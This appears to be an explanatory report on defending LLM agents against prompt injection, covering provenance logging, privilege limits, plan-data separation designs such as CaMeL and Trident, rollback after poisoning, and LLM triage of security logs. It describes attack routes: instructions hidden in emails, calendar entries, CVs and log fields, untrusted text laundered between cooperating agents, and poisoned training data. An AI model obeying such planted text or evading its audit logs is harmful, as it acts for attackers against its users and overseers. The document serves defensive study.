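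*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes making a record whenever the software around a model moves content, such as when it reads a web page, loads a note, shortens an old conversation, calls a tool or passes work to another agent. Each record lists where the content came from and how far to trust it. Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 artificial runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Tracing backwards through the records identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls. The figure fell to 48.3% when the records left out where each piece of text came from.

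The researchers designed both the faults and the records meant to expose them, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace. Only 20 of the faulty runs began with an injected instruction. The gap between the two kinds of log is still believable, because many faults occurred between tool calls, and a log of tool calls doesn't record what happens there.

An attacker who controls an agent might also try to alter its log. Shah and Kathrotia keep the records in a store that the agent cannot change, and each record includes a hash of the one before it, so editing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Neither measure helps if the agent does something the software never records, such as an action inside a helper script.

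### Storage, privacy and hashes

Shah and Kathrotia's records average only 524 bytes because they contain hashes and pointers instead of full text. A run with 1,000 records takes up about half a megabyte, so a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Storing the full text would take about 40 times as much space if each piece averaged 20 kilobytes. Screenshots are larger still, and a thousand can take up hundreds of megabytes or more. A hash cannot replace a screenshot that somebody needs to look at.

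Logging full text also creates a privacy problem, because a complete log of an email assistant contains a second copy of everything it read, including messages from people outside the company and any passwords in them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest putting only hashes and pointers in the main log and keeping the text in a separate store that is encrypted or that few people can access. For sensitive identifiers they recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash of a phone number, a thief could hash every possible number until one matched.

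Logging a hash of what an agent read, instead of the text itself, saves space and protects privacy, but investigators of an injection usually need the text as well. If the agent read an email that is still in the mailbox, they can hash the email and compare the result with the logged hash. If the attacker's text was on a web page that has since changed, the hash shows only that the page is different, and they cannot recover the original text from it. They also cannot use the hash to find a reworded copy sent to a colleague.

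The retention period should depend on how long the text can influence the agent. A company that deleted full text after 30 days would have lost the email by the time the supplier complained. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any session that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. OWASP recommends a forensic hold once an incident is known, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy the evidence.

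### Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger make payments, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to make them either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) similarly state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

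In the invoice example, the agent read the email three weeks before it made the payment. The restriction has to stay attached to the text when the agent saves it to memory, or the agent will start its next session with full privileges and an untrusted sender's claim in its notes. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which memory systems dropped a source's limits when they merged notes, in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each stored note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

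Labels can also spread too far. If every action after an untrusted email counts as untrusted, an agent that reads mail all day soon cannot do anything. *Trident* (2026), which presents a design for restricting agents, calls this label creep.

A narrower restriction is to allow only approved destinations. In one of *Trident*'s examples, an administrator allows payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on file, and the account number must come from the supplier's record. This rule would have stopped the payment of March 24 without assessing the email or the note. An attacker could still cause a payment to the wrong approved supplier or for the wrong amount under the cap. An approved web domain may also forward data elsewhere, as EchoLeak showed.

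Google uses such restrictions in Workspace. According to Gavish, a central policy engine controls when the user must confirm an action, which web addresses the software cleans up, and which tools an agent may use in sequence. Engineers can change these rules faster than they can retrain a detector.

Human confirmation works only if people read the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. In *Trident*'s tests, described below, the agent asked for approval about once per attacked task, and fewer than one request in ten showed the attacker's action. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, while 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. With users as careless as Anthropic's testers, the success rate would be close to that range.

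### Separating the plan from untrusted text

A more thorough approach is to choose the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant first commits to two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

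Other patterns divide the work between models. When an agent collects a month's invoices, a separate model could read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be included, but it could not make the main agent send other files to a stranger. The same design would stop one candidate's CV from affecting another's score, but hidden text could still improve the score of the CV it is in.

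CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, combines these ideas. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that contains every tool call the task may need.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the program asks for, such as a date or a summary.
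3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

The privileged model refers to the extracted values only by variable name, so the attacker's text is never part of its input. That text can still affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

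### What separation costs

The main drawback is that the agent no longer completes some tasks. *Trident* compares several designs on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks. In most of the new tasks, the agent has to read outside text to find out what to do, such as when a user asks it to deal with whatever a caterer's email requests.

The comparison includes two other existing designs. In Progent, a model writes permission rules from the user's request and updates them as results arrive. FIDES labels data by how far to trust it and hides untrusted values from the model that plans. *Trident*'s own design adds a third model to CaMeL's two, which writes the rules and never reads outside text. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

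| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attack success rate | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Cost per AgentDojo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | $0.012 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | $0.034 |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% | $0.028 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | $0.025 |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | $0.026 |
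| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | $0.119 |

The attack success rates assume that the user approves every request. CaMeL stopped all the attacks but completed about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. It did much worse on ReplanInject, because a program written in advance cannot include actions that the agent learns about only by reading the email. The same researchers built Trident and ReplanInject, so the last row may be biased in Trident's favour. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more of the attacked ReplanInject tasks than Trident did (75.2% against 64.4%).

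The trade-off between security and completed tasks can look worse with a stronger model. CaMeL cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from 86.6% to 46.4%, although the undefended model had already resisted every attack in that test. CaMeL's extra protection would matter against attacks that the test did not include.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller drop in task completion on a benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may therefore shrink as models get better at writing programs in advance, though the difference from *Trident*'s result may also reflect the different tasks.

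They also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains an injected instruction, and a coordinating agent puts the summary in its message to a third agent. The third agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so it also emails the summary to the attacker. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed between them.

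The researchers closed the gap by sending instructions and data separately between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the new version. On the industrial tasks, the change lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average.

Trident instead lets the planning model receive limited information from untrusted text. The planner can submit only queries with a fixed set of possible answers, and software counts the bits it receives, one for a yes-or-no answer and three for a choice among eight options. If answers may use β bits and signals such as failed requests may use σ bits, then, with everything else unchanged, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible events. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

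A total budget of 10 bits would limit the attacker to at most 1,024 possibilities. But the median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for other signals, and 24 bits allow about 17 million possibilities. The researchers set the budgets too high to affect their main results, which they attribute to the permission rules, user review and hiding the text.

Separation can also make an agent slower and more expensive. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) tested a web agent that plans its response to each element of a page in isolation. The agent lost functionality on only a small share of 1,091 harmless tasks, but the median planning time rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds and the median cost from $0.0021 to $0.0045. Some of the planning could run while the browser carries out earlier steps.

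### Rolling back after an attack

If an attack succeeds, the company has to stop the agent and restore the state from before the attack. OWASP advises disabling the agent's credentials and tools from outside the agent, because a compromised agent may not follow an instruction to stop.

Restoring the files that an agent changed may not fully undo an attack, because the attacker's text may remain in the agent's memory, the conversation record or the cache, where the model's server stores calculations to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which cached calculations from a cancelled step changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

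Poisoned models are harder to restore. A developer can sign a dataset or model with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who released the file and whether anyone has altered it since. But a developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages will sign that model too.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, assumes that developers will discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where they got public training data, and recommends recording each page's address and collection date, so that they can check whether a reported attack reached their data.

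Rollback works only if a clean version exists. If the poison entered with the latest round of fine-tuning, the developer can return to the previous version and repeat that round without the suspect data. If it entered during pre-training, every later version may have inherited it. The developer would then have to train a model from scratch or try to remove the behaviour through further training, an approach that has had mixed results. ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", but it may be impossible to tell which states are free of a hidden backdoor.

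### Language models that read security logs

Many security teams now use language models to summarise alerts and suggest responses, and attackers can write parts of what these models read. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that a web server may log the browser name a visitor sends, which can be any text. If the request triggers an alert, the SIEM passes that text to the model. An attacker can also add an instruction to the description of an internet address in a public list of threats. The instruction has no effect until an alert makes the SIEM look up that address.

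A successful injection could make the model dismiss a real alert or act against the wrong target. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence with two parts. The first part is a proxy, a program between the SIEM and the model. Before the model reads a log entry, the proxy uses a model to check whether the entry only describes an attack or contains instructions of its own. The proxy also checks the answer for private data before passing it on.

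The researchers used 200 log entries with adversarial text and 1,000 ordinary ones. Without the proxy, the model detected 25.0% of the adversarial entries and flagged no ordinary ones. With the proxy, the detection rate was 94.5% and the false-positive rate was 0.1%.

That false-positive rate comes from a single error in 1,000 entries, so the true rate could be more than 0.5%. The adversarial entries also represent real attacks on a security team poorly. The researchers took them from collections of jailbreaks, which mostly ask a model for harmful content, and inserted them into log entries. An attacker would more likely write something that resembles a normal log message and suggests that an alert is harmless. The test did not include attackers who revised their text after seeing how the proxy responded.

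The proxy also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because an entry that passes needs three model calls in sequence. At that speed, one machine would take about 39 hours to process 10,000 alerts. Using a small model to decide which entries needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds but also lowered the detection rate to 58.0%. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system should run with a delay or with a person reviewing its suggestions.

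The second part limits what a missed injection can do. The model can only choose from a fixed set of actions, such as blocking an internet address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and supply the details. It cannot write commands itself. Ordinary software checks that the details have the right form, inserts them into a prepared command and checks the result again.

This prevents an attacker from using the model to run arbitrary code, but the attacker may still influence which permitted action the model chooses. Checking that an internet address is written correctly does not show whether it belongs to an intruder or a major customer. A list of addresses and accounts that the software must never block would reduce this risk, as would human approval for the most disruptive actions.

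### What official guidance asks for

The NCSC, ETSI and OWASP broadly agree. Writing for the NCSC, David C favours limits enforced by ordinary software over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. His recommendations follow the structure of an earlier version of ETSI's standard.

ETSI separates requirements from recommendations:

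| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of poisoning |
| Permissions | Give the AI system only the access it needs | n/a |
| Models | Publish hashes of components given to others; test released models again before using them | Monitor internal states where this would help security |
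| Prompts | Keep an audit trail of the prompts in the system | Log every change to system prompts |

These requirements bind only organisations that adopt the standard or accept it in a contract. European countries had until September 30, 2026 to publish it as a national standard, but publication does not make it law. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard.

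The NCSC and OWASP guidance, NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS are also voluntary. ATLAS is a catalogue that gives each attack technique a name and number. Gazani and colleagues use it to match their defences to techniques such as prompt injection and tool misuse. A security team could label its alerts the same way, but the labels would not show that a defence works.

OWASP cites two binding EU laws. DORA covers the digital resilience of financial firms, and Article 12 of the AI Act covers record-keeping by high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists. These include recruitment, so the rules would cover a CV screener. For AI built into regulated products, the rules will apply from August 2, 2028.

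The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal. By October 2026 the EU had listed only one, on quality management, and European standards bodies were still developing the rest.
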